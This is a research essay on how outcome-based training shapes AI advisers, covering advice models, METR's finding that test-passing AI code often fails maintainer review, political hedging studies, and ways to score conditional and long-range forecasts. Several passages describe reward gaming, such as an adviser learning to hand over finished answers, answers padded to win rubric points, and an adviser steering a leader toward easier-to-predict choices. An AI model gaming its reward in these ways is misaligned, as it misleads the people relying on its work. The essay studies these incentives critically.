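In a follow-up, *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) tested whether the adviser's own skill extends to new kinds of work. They paused a model partway through a task, generated 16 different pieces of advice, and let the model continue from the same point with each one. They rewarded the advice that led to success. On questions that require combining several documents, the trained adviser raised the success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%, compared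 with 23.3% for the same adviser without training.

Polezhaev and colleagues then moved advisers trained on such questions to harder web searches and to simulated customer service, with no further training. Across two advisers, two advised models and three kinds of task, the average success rate was higher with advice in 11 of 12 comparisons, though many of the gains were small and some could be chance. In the twelfth, on web searches, the rate was 44.5% with advice and 48.8% without. On searches, the adviser mostly recommended looking for more evidence or stopping to answer, while in customer service it more often suggested checking the facts of the case or asking the customer a question.

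This is some of the best evidence that outcome training can improve advice beyond the tasks it scores. An adviser that has learned when to ask for more information may be better at noticing that it doesn't know what a head of government is trying to achieve. But every new task still had a definite success or failure, whereas somebody would have to define success for the energy cap. If the definition were lower household bills by spring, the adviser would learn to lower bills by then, and it would take future taxpayers into account only if they somehow affected that result.

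Polezhaev and colleagues also warn that on tasks that need no outside information, an adviser may learn to solve the whole problem and tell the other model to copy the answer. This strategy can maximize the reward. A political adviser trained the same way might learn to hand over a finished decision, even though the head of government needs to understand the choice.

### Code that passes its tests

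In software, the checkable part of a job can be compared directly with the rest. Automatic tests can establish whether a program behaves correctly on particular inputs, but not whether other programmers can understand the code or whether its documentation is good.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared these tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Reviewers judged whether a project could accept an AI agent's work without substantial extra effort, checking for missing functions and for poor documentation, formatting and test coverage. According to *METR Research Update*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, the agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use without changes. The comparison covered only 18 tasks from two projects, and the post advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

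METR later ran a larger study with people who maintain the software projects. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Depending on the model, they would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the changes that passed the automatic tests. They also approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The approval rate for AI changes that passed the tests was about 18 to 35 percentage points lower than that.

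In a small check described in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the tests wrongly rejected good work on only one of 27 problems, so nearly all the disagreement came from work that passed the tests and failed the review. Not all the problems were matters of style. daily.dev's summary of the study, which has the same title, lists changes that broke other code or failed at their main purpose. Some of the gap therefore exists because the tests did not fully check whether the code worked, which they are supposed to do.

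METR did not compare models before and after training, so its studies can't show that training on tests made the rest of the code worse. The rest may have improved, but more slowly than the scored part. The studies do show how misleading the scored part can be as a guide to the whole, even in a field where experts largely agree on what good work looks like. Experts on energy policy agree much less, so a similar gap between the scored part and the rest would be harder to find in a political memo.

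### What separates a stall from a decline

The results fit the covariance rule from the theory of scoring, under which training changes an unscored quality only as far as that quality varies with the reward. In Yin and colleagues' maths training, the scored answers contained no conversation, so the reward favoured neither better nor worse conversation, and the Llama model's conversation stayed about the same. In the rubric experiment, the scored and unscored qualities belonged to the same answer. Longer answers earned more points but were less concise and often less relevant, so training made answers worse on both.

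Where the unscored part improved, it used the same skill as the scored part or helped produce the result. Calibration used the same skill, since a model has to estimate how reliable its answers are for both forecasts and science questions. The trained advisers helped produce the result, because their advice affected whether the task succeeded.

This explanation is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, including their models, tasks and judges. For example, Yin and colleagues scored short final answers, while Mahmoud and colleagues used a checklist to score long ones. A direct test would train one copy of a model on separate forecasting questions and another on whole policy memos, with the memos scored only on the forecasts they contain. The same people would then grade both copies' passages on future taxpayers without knowing which copy wrote them.

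If the explanation is right, the first copy's passages should stay about as good as they were. This case is closest to current forecasting systems such as *Future-as-Label*. The second copy's passages should decline more, because adding forecasts or replacing uncertain ones with safe ones can raise the memo's score.

The graders should also ask the model about future taxpayers directly, because it may leave out things it is able to write. In the rubric experiment, the original model met about 75% of the medical criteria, by weight, when the researchers put them in its instructions. Without them it met about 25%, and training never closed that gap. A model that writes two bland sentences on future taxpayers in a memo may therefore be able to write a good page about them if the head of government asks.

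## How models answer political questions, and whether they change the question

Recasting a question means answering a different one, which is a separate fault from answering the original question badly. For example, a memo on whether to cap energy prices with little about future taxpayers may be a bad answer, but it still addresses whether to cap them.

No published study appears to have trained a model on outcomes and then checked whether it replaces open questions with checkable ones. But researchers have documented cases in which people and software made that substitution before training began, and have recorded how ordinary commercial models handle political questions. This evidence is indirect, but it helps show what a proper test would need.

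### Three places where the question can change

The designer of a training method can choose an easier kind of task for the model to practise. An automated question-writing pipeline can turn an open subject into a narrow question. The trained model can also answer a narrower question than the open one it was asked, and the recasting claim is about this last case.

A team at Baidu changed the question so that they could use a verifier for creative writing and matters of opinion, which have no correct answer to check (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*). They took about 20,000 requests from existing datasets, each with two replies and a record of which one people or other models had preferred. Instead of asking their model to write a reply, they showed it both and asked which was better. The verifier then only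 had to check whether the model's answer, A or B, matched the recorded preference.

They compared this with ordinary training, in which the model writes replies and a reward model grades them. The scores below are averages over seven tests of conversation, creative writing and following instructions.

| Starting model | Before training | Trained with a reward model | Trained mostly on multiple choice |
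|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 14 billion parameters | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| Reasoning model, 8 billion parameters | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Ordinary assistant, 14 billion parameters | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

Training the models to choose between answers therefore seems to have made them better at writing answers. This result calls for some caution because language models graded most of the tests, and nearly half of the larger reasoning model's advantage over reward-model training came from a single conversation test. When Zhang and colleagues trained on multiple choice alone, replies became very short, presumably because the models only had to give a letter to get the reward. Adding a little ordinary writing practice fixed this.

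Changing the training question isn't necessarily harmful, but the "correct" answer in this method is only the reply that somebody preferred. To use the method on energy memos, a developer would need pairs of memos and someone to judge which memo in each pair was better. That person would weigh the interests of poor households against those of future taxpayers, and the model would then be trained on their judgment as if it were a fact.

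*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is an example of a pipeline changing the question. The researchers point out that policy analysis involves weighing trade-offs and understanding competing ideologies, and that existing tests don't cover this well. In their own pipeline, a language model reads a government document and writes questions about it, each with the passage that contains the answer. Some questions ask for a solution to a practical problem. A judge model then checks whether the reply's main idea matches the document and whether the reply contains anything the document doesn't cover.

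Suppose the document is a law capping energy prices, and the question is how to help households with their bills. The expected answer is a cap, so a model that suggested insulating homes would probably be marked wrong, even if the idea was good. Yang and colleagues trained small models on 2,500 of their questions. This training could teach the models to repeat existing policy when someone asks for advice.

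### Hedging on human rights

Most studies of how models answer political questions look for political bias or *hedging*, which means avoiding commitment by balancing opposing views or adding caveats. An adviser that gives a calibrated probability commits to a number, so it isn't hedging.

In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) looked for hedging on questions where they thought it was inappropriate. They wrote 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a certain group should have the right to seek asylum, and asked them about 205 national and ethnic groups. Seven models, all now superseded, gave 4,738 answers each.

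The researchers counted an answer as hedging if it gave an opposing view equal weight, mentioned one but played it down, or hinted at one without elaborating. They didn't count answers that raised an opposing view only to refute it, discussed philosophical limits of the right itself, offered neutrality as the only alternative, or described how far a country protects the right in practice. Two language models coded the answers, and an answer counted as hedging only if both labeled it that way.

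Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups and GPT-4.1 for 10.7%. The other five models hedged for 2.4% to 7.8%. In four of the seven models, hedging depended significantly on which group the question named. No model hedged about slavery or torture, and hedging was most common on the right to take part in elections. Adding "given their history" to the question made every model hedge more.

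Answers about how far a country protects a right come closest to recasting in this study. The question is whether a group *should* have a right, but it is easier to check whether the group *does* have it. Such answers made up 67% of those that didn't count as hedging. However, the six commercial models nearly always affirmed the right as well, so they must usually have given the facts in addition to an answer, not in place of one.

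### Neutral writing in sixteen languages

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, studied longer pieces of writing. They asked 11 models for texts such as news articles, editorials and reports on 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten meant to be neutral, for a total of about 74,000.

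They then placed each neutral passage on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). To do this, they used software to convert each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against.

The neutral point moved with the language of the prompt, which accounted for 62% of the systematic variation. The choice of model accounted for only 12%. But systematic variation was just 12% of the total. The other 88% was among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. This variation remained when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice, so they attribute it to the wording of the prompts.

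A separate language model compared 12,318 pairs of passages, one for and one against a position, and rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. In its ratings, the uneven pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Passages against a position also scored 0.43 points higher for hedging on a five-point scale. The amount of unevenness is uncertain, because another judge model rated about 3% of pairs uneven and the researchers didn't validate these grades against human ratings. But in all the judges' ratings, the unevenness was concentrated in the same topics and favoured the same side.

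The researchers found no clear difference between value-laden and technical topics in how much language affected models' answers, though they had expected it to matter more for value-laden ones. Answers about democracy shifted most with language, and those about renewable energy shifted least.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that a model's political leaning depends on which test researchers use. When asked to vote on real Swiss ballot proposals, GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers in four languages, while the answers from Mistral's and Meta's models varied a lot between languages.

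These results make recasting harder to measure. If rewording a request can change a supposedly neutral passage this much, we would learn very little from comparing two advisers on one question about the energy cap.

### Guessing the reasons for Romanian bills

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, used material closer to a political adviser's daily work. They gave six models the contents of 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the official explanatory memorandum that most likely accompanied each one. Each model did this five times per bill, producing 450 memoranda in total. A judge model compared these with the real memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5 on coverage of the arguments, factual agreement and overall closeness.

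Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scored 4.63 or 4.64 for closeness, and three Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.00. The models did best on bills that put EU directives into Romanian law or changed procedures, which averaged 4.53. They did worst on politically unusual bills, such as one reserving money for a particular religious institution, which averaged 3.93. Some memoranda had the right kinds of argument but contained invented article numbers or wrong dates. The judge never gave a score below 3 and tended to prefer longer memoranda, so the scores may be too high.

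Lucau and Voicu asked the models to predict the official reasons, and the models did so without changing the question. The researchers changed their own question, however, because they wanted to know how reliable the models are as political advisers but measured how closely the models could reproduce an official argument. For example, the official case for a price cap might not mention public debt. A model that raised the subject might be giving better advice, but its memorandum would be less like the original.

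### Why hedging is weak evidence

Developers deliberately train commercial models to present both sides of political questions. This training could explain why an adviser gives a precise forecast for January inflation but says there are good arguments on both sides about fairness. The hedging by itself is therefore not evidence that outcome scoring has taught the model that only the forecast counts.

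According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has rewarded its models since early 2024 for showing certain character traits, including discussing different perspectives on subjects such as gun control without taking sides. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company still trains for even-handedness and also adds instructions about political neutrality to conversations in its own app. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an automated grader that penalizes a model for presenting political opinions as its own or for covering only one side.

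Governments can add to this pressure. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, requires US agencies to include ideological neutrality terms in their contracts for language models. The US Department of Energy (2026) issued its own purchasing guidance on this rule in May. Developers who want to sell to the government now have a commercial reason to keep their models from making partisan judgments, although the rule allows such judgments when a user asks for them.

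Researchers also disagree about whether hedging is a fault. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, and treated a higher figure as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often. Javed and colleagues counted most mentions of opposing views against a model, because they believe questions about basic human rights have one right answer. Some balance is appropriate when a model is asked whether to cap energy prices, because that question doesn't have one right answer.

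Training a model to be even-handed might itself cause it to recast questions. A model that has learned not to say whether a cap is fair still has to reply, and it can do so safely by predicting whether parliament will pass the cap. So if a commercial model recast questions, its developers' caution about politics would be as plausible a cause as outcome scoring.

### Breaking a question down or replacing it

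Only some forecasts given in reply to political questions recast the question. Suppose a head of government asks whether to cap energy prices this winter, and an adviser replies that parliament has a 72% chance of passing a cap by March. The forecast may be excellent, but it doesn't address whether the cap is a good idea. It is also partly a forecast of the leader's own decision, since parliament is unlikely to pass a cap that the government opposes.

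Another adviser estimates that the cap would keep about 400,000 households from falling behind on their bills this winter and would cost €8 billion, all of it borrowed. It also estimates a 35% chance that the largest energy companies will cut their investment plans within a year. The adviser adds that these figures don't settle whether the relief is worth the debt, or whether spending the money on insulation would do more good.

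Both advisers answered with numbers, but the second adviser's estimates bear on the decision, and the adviser said what they leave undecided. This is useful decomposition, or breaking a hard question into easier parts, as good human analysts routinely do. Merely counting the forecasts would make it seem that the second adviser had changed the question more.

Many replies would fall between these two. An adviser could give the same three estimates and stop, leaving the reader to assume they cover everything. Or it could conclude that the cap is "therefore" justified, without saying how it weighed the relief against the debt.

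An adviser can also be right to change the question. If it tells a leader that price is the wrong target and badly insulated homes are the real problem, the new question is probably more relevant than the leader's and certainly no easier to check. A reply counts as recasting only if the new question is both easier to check and less relevant than the original.

### A test that could tell them apart

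A direct test could extend the one suggested for neglect. Researchers would start with a base model that has had no training in political even-handedness, teach it to follow instructions, make four copies, and train three of them further.

| Copy | What it practises | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Forecasting questions that someone else wrote | Accurate probabilities |
| Scored memo writer | Policy memos on open questions | Accurate probabilities for whatever checkable claims it includes |
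| Approved memo writer | The same policy memos | A reward model's grade for the whole memo |
| Untrained copy | Nothing further | Nothing |

All four copies would then be asked the same open political questions, with identical wording for each copy. The phrasing should vary from question to question, so that the result doesn't depend on one way of asking. Coders would rate the shuffled answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The two replies about the energy cap are examples of what the coders would look for.

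| What coders record | "A 72% chance that parliament passes the cap by March" | The reply with three estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: how much would the claims affect the decision? | Hardly at all | A lot |
| Horizon: when will the claims resolve? | By March | From this winter to never |
| Value premises: does the reply say what it assumes is important? | No | Yes, it names relief and debt and leaves the weighing to the leader |

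A model trained on forecasts may end every answer with a percentage, which would let coders identify it. To keep the coding blind, one group could extract the claims from each answer, and another could rate the claims' relevance without seeing the original text.

A model can gain from making easy claims only if it is free to choose its claims, so the scored memo writer should recast questions more than the other copies do. If the forecaster recasts them just as much, the more likely cause is a habit of answering with probabilities. If the approved memo writer does so just as much, outcome scores aren't needed to explain the recasting, and the graders may just prefer numbers. If no copy recasts questions more than the untrained one, the result would count against the claim that outcome training causes this bias, at least for models of that size and amount of training.

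Coders would probably disagree quite often about whether a model had changed the question. The nearest existing coding scheme, CLARITY, classifies politicians' answers to interviewers. According to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), it splits questions with several parts into single questions, then sorts the answers into types such as deflection, dodging and partial answers. It would be sensible to split political questions for an AI adviser in the same way. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports agreement between human coders of 0.64 on whether a reply was clear, ambivalent or a refusal, but only 0.48 on the exact type of evasion. Only 31% of the dataset's 3,756 answers from White House interviews were explicit replies, so this behaviour is not unique to AI.

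The test would be feasible. If training doubled the share of recast answers from 10% to 20%, about 200 questions per copy would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Coding the answers from four copies would take two coders about 270 hours in total, if each spent ten minutes per answer. Training small models could be fairly quick, since each of Zhang and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours on 32 graphics processors.

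### What officials ask for

Recasting questions would matter most if officials ask advisers for things that are hard to score. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes a year of research on a tool that finds and summarizes evidence about policies around the world. Nesta, a British innovation charity, built the tool, tested it on live policy questions with 40 people in the health department and ten in the Cabinet Office, and interviewed current and former officials.

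Officials most consistently wanted a wider range of options. Their departments often start with a few familiar ideas, and the officials wanted to know what other countries had tried and how well it had worked. A former deputy director at the Cabinet Office called British policy parochial. An adviser that met this demand might respond to the question about capping prices by describing how other countries had insulated their homes. Outcome scores mostly don't reward this kind of strategic framing.

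Former advisers at No. 10, the prime minister's office, wanted a quicker way to see what the balance of evidence suggested before they asked a department for detailed work or wrote to the prime minister. An AI adviser that changes the question could do the most damage in this setting, because a confident forecast looks like a finished answer and people have little time to notice that it answers a different question.

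One research officer said that the tool saved a great deal of time in finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. The tool's makers wrote this account, mostly from the comments of satisfied users, and they don't say how often officials asked for each kind of help.

Officials who want a broad view of the evidence also depend on how someone has set up the AI tool. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI. In one, an automated pipeline sent each document to a language model and produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine using criteria they had written. Different criteria could have produced nine different themes. Turobov and Coyle conclude that whoever writes the criteria decides which themes exist.

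The same applies to a tool that collects evidence on energy bills. If its instructions are to group policies by their effect on prices, insulation may never appear as an option, and the official reading the summary won't know it is missing.

### Should advisers leave values to leaders?

There is a good case that AI advisers shouldn't judge fairness. Voters can't remove a language model the way they can remove a head of government who leaves too much debt to future taxpayers. A few companies' models may also advise many governments, so one company's view of fairness could spread widely without anybody having chosen it. If weighing households against taxpayers is the leader's job, it isn't a serious problem that outcome scoring doesn't teach advisers to do it.

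This is a strong argument against letting an adviser make the final decision, but it doesn't mean an adviser can avoid value judgments. Its choices of measure, period and comparison each favour somebody, even if the memo never mentions fairness. Inflation reflects prices across the whole economy, while the number of households behind on their bills reflects only people in difficulty. Looking only at effects up to March leaves out future taxpayers, who won't have paid anything by then. Comparing the cap only with doing nothing leaves out insulation.

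Even when an adviser leaves values to the leader, some of the remaining questions are ones of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called these questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and trans-science* (1972). A letter to the journal that published his essay, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, suggested separating questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. The energy cap involves something like both, since its effect never resolves but total investment over ten years eventually does.

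An adviser has to use judgment on such questions, and values can influence that judgment. For example, it has to decide how sure to be before warning that the cap will reduce investment. A false alarm could deprive poor households of relief this winter, while a missed warning could leave later customers with higher bills. Philosophers of science call this problem *inductive risk*. Training on outcomes helps with part of it, because an adviser that reports a well-calibrated 35% chance lets the leader decide how much risk is acceptable, though someone still has to choose which risks to estimate.

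The adviser could reasonably say what it has counted and what it has left out, and leave the weighing to the leader. Even an adviser trained never to take sides could do this. If the cap costs €8 billion and keeps 400,000 households from falling behind, that is €20,000 per household. The adviser should add that this figure excludes the benefit of lower bills for millions of other households. If insulation could protect the same 400,000 households for €12,000 each, but only from next winter, the leader can decide whether protecting them this winter is worth the extra €8,000 per household.

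## Trials of ways to score harder questions

Outcome training scores only the near-term forecast in the energy answer. Neglect and recasting would matter less if developers could score the other parts too. Researchers have tried asking what will happen if a policy goes ahead, replaying simulated worlds, using prices from betting markets, and scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other.

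### Scoring the branch that happens

Suppose an adviser makes two conditional forecasts, giving January inflation a 60% chance of exceeding 3% if the government caps energy prices and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Once the government has decided, developers can score the forecast for the option it chose and have to discard the other. If governments choose the cap four times out of five, developers can score only a fifth of the no-cap forecasts.

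Scoring only the branch that happens works as long as the forecaster has no influence on the decision, but an adviser is there to influence it. Suppose the adviser believes inflation has a 90% chance of exceeding 3% without the cap and a 60% chance with it. An honest forecast then has an expected Brier loss of 0.09 without the cap and 0.24 with it, so the adviser scores better by talking the leader out of the cap, simply because inflation is easier to predict without it. Developers can avoid this incentive by training only on decisions in which the model played no part.

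The forecast for the other branch can still be checked for consistency with the adviser's other forecasts. If the adviser gives the cap a 50% chance and inflation above 3% a 50% chance overall, then a forecast of 60% with the cap requires a forecast of 40% without it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed checks of this kind, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies similar ones to stock returns several years ahead. But forecasts of 70% with the cap and 30% without it would also pass such checks.

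AI forecasters seem to do worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested this in about late 2025 and found a significant gap, apparently because the models didn't fully grasp the concept. The institute doesn't appear to have published the test, so the size of the gap is unknown. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute finds the two about level on ordinary questions.

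The institute's researchers have since published *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes conditional questions. It uses Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization* in which rival nations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers let the computer play eight games to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times with different random events. If something happens in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, its true chance is about 30%. They could therefore remove luck from the score by measuring only the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability.

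Each of 24 models read a report on the game at turn 60 and made a forecast, then learned one fact about what happened later and forecast again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they often misjudged how far to move. Their average error after learning the fact was 0.119, about the same as if they had kept their original forecasts. Ignoring the fact and using the event's frequency in other games would have given an average error of 0.064, and no model did better.

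This result doesn't confirm that conditionals are especially hard, because no model beat forecasts based on how often the outcome occurred in other games on ordinary Freeciv questions with uncertain answers either. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings where the researchers could choose the setting, and they saw only a summary of each game.

### When a correct forecast gives bad advice

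Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a leader about what a policy does. Suppose gas prices affect both inflation and the government's decision.

| Gas price | Chance of this price | Chance of a cap | Chance of inflation above 3% with the cap | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Low | 50% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The cap lowers the chance of high inflation by ten points whatever gas costs. But 80% of the winters with a cap are winters with expensive gas, so the correct conditional forecast with the cap is

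0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%,

and without the cap it is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%.

A leader who compared these two numbers would conclude that the cap makes high inflation 20 percentage points more likely. If the government instead tossed a coin to decide whether to impose the cap, the chances of high inflation would be 45% with the cap and 55% without it, and the comparison would show the cap's true effect, a reduction of 10 percentage points.

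Outcome scores make this worse. Because the outcomes follow the 60% and 40%, a model that answered 45% and 55% would add 0.0225 to its expected Brier loss, whichever branch happened. Training would therefore push it towards 60% and 40%, the numbers that mislead the leader, and the developers would in effect have changed the leader's question.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses mask mandates as an example of the same problem. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if a government introduces one, because governments are more likely to introduce mandates when an epidemic is bad.

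One remedy is to forecast separately for each gas price. In the example, this recovers the ten-point effect, but only because gas prices are the only common cause. Alexander suggests that AI could do this for many causes at once. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast. But only one of the 1,024 forecasts could be checked against what happened, and the forecaster would have to think of the right variables.

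FutureSearch already sells forecasts of this kind. Its conditional tool forecasts an outcome with and without some condition, while a separate tool, decision(), forecasts the result of each option open to the user. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* correctly describes decision() as answering a causal question and recommends the tool for anything the user controls, but gives no accuracy figures for it. Alexander says no studies show how well products like this work.

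The guide also advises treating a condition as irrelevant to the outcome if the two conditional forecasts are nearly identical. But a leader shouldn't conclude from similar forecasts that a policy has no effect. If governments brought in the cap in 60% of winters with expensive gas and 40% of winters with cheap gas, both conditional forecasts in the example would be 50%, even though the cap would lower the chance of high inflation by ten percentage points.

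### Replaying a game with one change

In a game, a researcher can load a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, proposed testing human forecasters this way in 2017, using reports of computer-played *Civilization* games. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested AI forecasters this way in *ForecastBench-Sim*, an earlier paper on the benchmark. They took saved Freeciv games, either switched one nation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and then continued the games.

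Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the chance of Y when X turns out to be true, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y when somebody makes X happen. In the energy example, where X is the cap and Y is inflation above 3%, the first probability is 60% and the second is 45%. Changing a saved game gives the second probability directly, because the change doesn't depend on how the nation was doing.

The results so far are hard to interpret. The paper reports small average gains on both changes for all nine models tested. In a check on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, an empty condition barely changed the Brier score (0.165 against 0.169), while the switch to a republic raised it to 0.360. The researchers conclude that the model was reacting to the change itself and not just to the conditional wording. But 0.360 is worse than always answering 50%, which seems at odds with the reported gains. The researchers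 describe these trials as demonstrations.

In the November benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested interventions in an epidemic simulator instead. Each model read about an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and predicted new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. This is encouraging, but that baseline is easy to beat. Only seven of 24 models beat a forecast from textbook epidemic equations when there was no vaccine.

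The question also specified that the vaccine cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. The equivalent for the energy cap would be telling the adviser how strongly energy companies react to it, which is much of what the leader wants to find out.

Simulation can also shorten the wait for long-run outcomes. Lee and colleagues used an open-source version of the city-building game *SimCity* as well, and could simulate ten game years of a city 1,000 times in under two minutes. A developer could therefore give an adviser thousands of ten-year questions to practise on, though this would help only if practice in a game improves forecasts about real countries.

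Lee and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether results from the game Freeciv carry over to real-world forecasting, but they found that models set their upper estimates too low in both settings. They asked models for a figure that the outcome should exceed only a quarter of the time. The outcome exceeded it 56% of the time in Freeciv at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in historical American measles data at 20 weeks ahead. The benchmark's rankings of models also closely match those on two real-world forecasting leaderboards, but only weakly match ForecastBench's. This agreement may mostly reflect the models' general ability, because none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero after the researchers adjusted for that ability.

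Alexander argues that although reality is harder to forecast than Freeciv, the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. That is plausible for the logic of conditionals, which is the same everywhere, but less so for politics, where people change their behaviour because they expect a policy. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while an energy company may cancel a power station because it thinks the next government will cap prices again. A simulator of the energy market could include such companies, but its designers would have to decide how the companies react, and the adviser would learn the designers' assumptions.

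### Learning from market prices

Real outcomes are also a noisy training signal, because on any single question an overconfident forecast can score better than a forecast of the true probability. Training works faster if developers can reward the model for matching the true probability. They rarely know it, but a betting market's price may come close.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis that appeared online in June 2026, first measured how much the noise hindered training. The experiment used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model was rewarded for getting close to the correct answer. For a second copy, Levy treated each correct answer as a percentage and replaced it with the result of a weighted coin toss, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. A third copy was rewarded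 only for correct formatting.

After training on 512 problems, the copy trained with true answers got about 75% right, the copy trained with coin tosses about 65%, and the copy trained only on formatting about 67.5%. With so few examples, the noisy rewards were therefore no better than no information about the answers.

Levy then trained models on the 512 yes-or-no questions with the most trading on Polymarket. Each model read a short summary of the news, and its reward was the log score it would expect if the market price were the true probability. With m as the price and p as the forecast, this is

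m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals m. Since the price is available immediately, developers don't have to wait for the event.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | Not trained |

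All three small models ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older commercial model. Their advantage probably depends on the summaries being short, because Claude improved much more than they did when Levy supplied longer ones. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reported that eight of the 1,024 summaries revealed the market price or something close to it, though this was too few to explain the gap.

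Levy tried to train models on outcomes alone, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. Turtel and colleagues succeeded in training on outcomes with about ten times as many questions, and Levy now thinks an unsuitable version of GRPO weakened the earlier outcome results. Training on prices therefore seems to be faster, but not the only method that works.

The scores measure how closely the models agreed with traders, not how often they were right. This matters less than it might seem on questions that have a market. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that several models on ForecastBench copied the market price when they saw it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August 2026, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested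 on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price it was given.

Market prices can't provide labels for questions that have no market, and Levy chose the most heavily traded markets, which makes the selection stronger. In principle, a market on energy investment in 2036 would provide a label today, but few traders would want to lock up money for ten years. A market on what inflation will be if the cap passes would have the same common-cause problem as any other conditional forecast.

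### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring divides skilled forecasters into two teams and scores each person on how closely they predict the other team's median forecast, so it needs neither an event nor a market. Karger and colleagues point out in their 2022 proposal that people forecasting 25 years ahead can therefore get feedback within days. The method can also score forecasts of a policy's effect. Organizers ask what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, so forecasters don't have to consider when a government would be likely to act.

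Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may agree on an answer without doing the work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three write the same number, even 0, they all win and nobody gains by changing alone, so each answer is an equilibrium.

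The lazy equilibria disappear if Anna always does the work, the others know that somebody does, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too, so they do it if the prize is worth the effort.

A more general version of the argument gives each forecaster two aims, being close to the truth θ and being close to the others' average. If α and π are the weights on these aims, the best forecast is

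(α × best estimate of θ + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

When everyone has independent and unbiased evidence, a forecaster's own evidence is the best guide to both the truth and the average forecast, so honest reporting is the best strategy. But the formula also rewards agreement when everyone shares a mistake. Suppose both teams rely on a study that finds price caps reduce energy investment by 5%, when the real figure is 20%. They will agree on 5% and score perfectly. A larger prize would not correct the error, because it would only encourage them to read the same study more carefully.

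Someone who knows the study is wrong has a reason to keep quiet. Karger and colleagues reply that in large teams, other people will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person's discovery doesn't move the team's median, so their argument holds only if that person shares the information and persuades the team.

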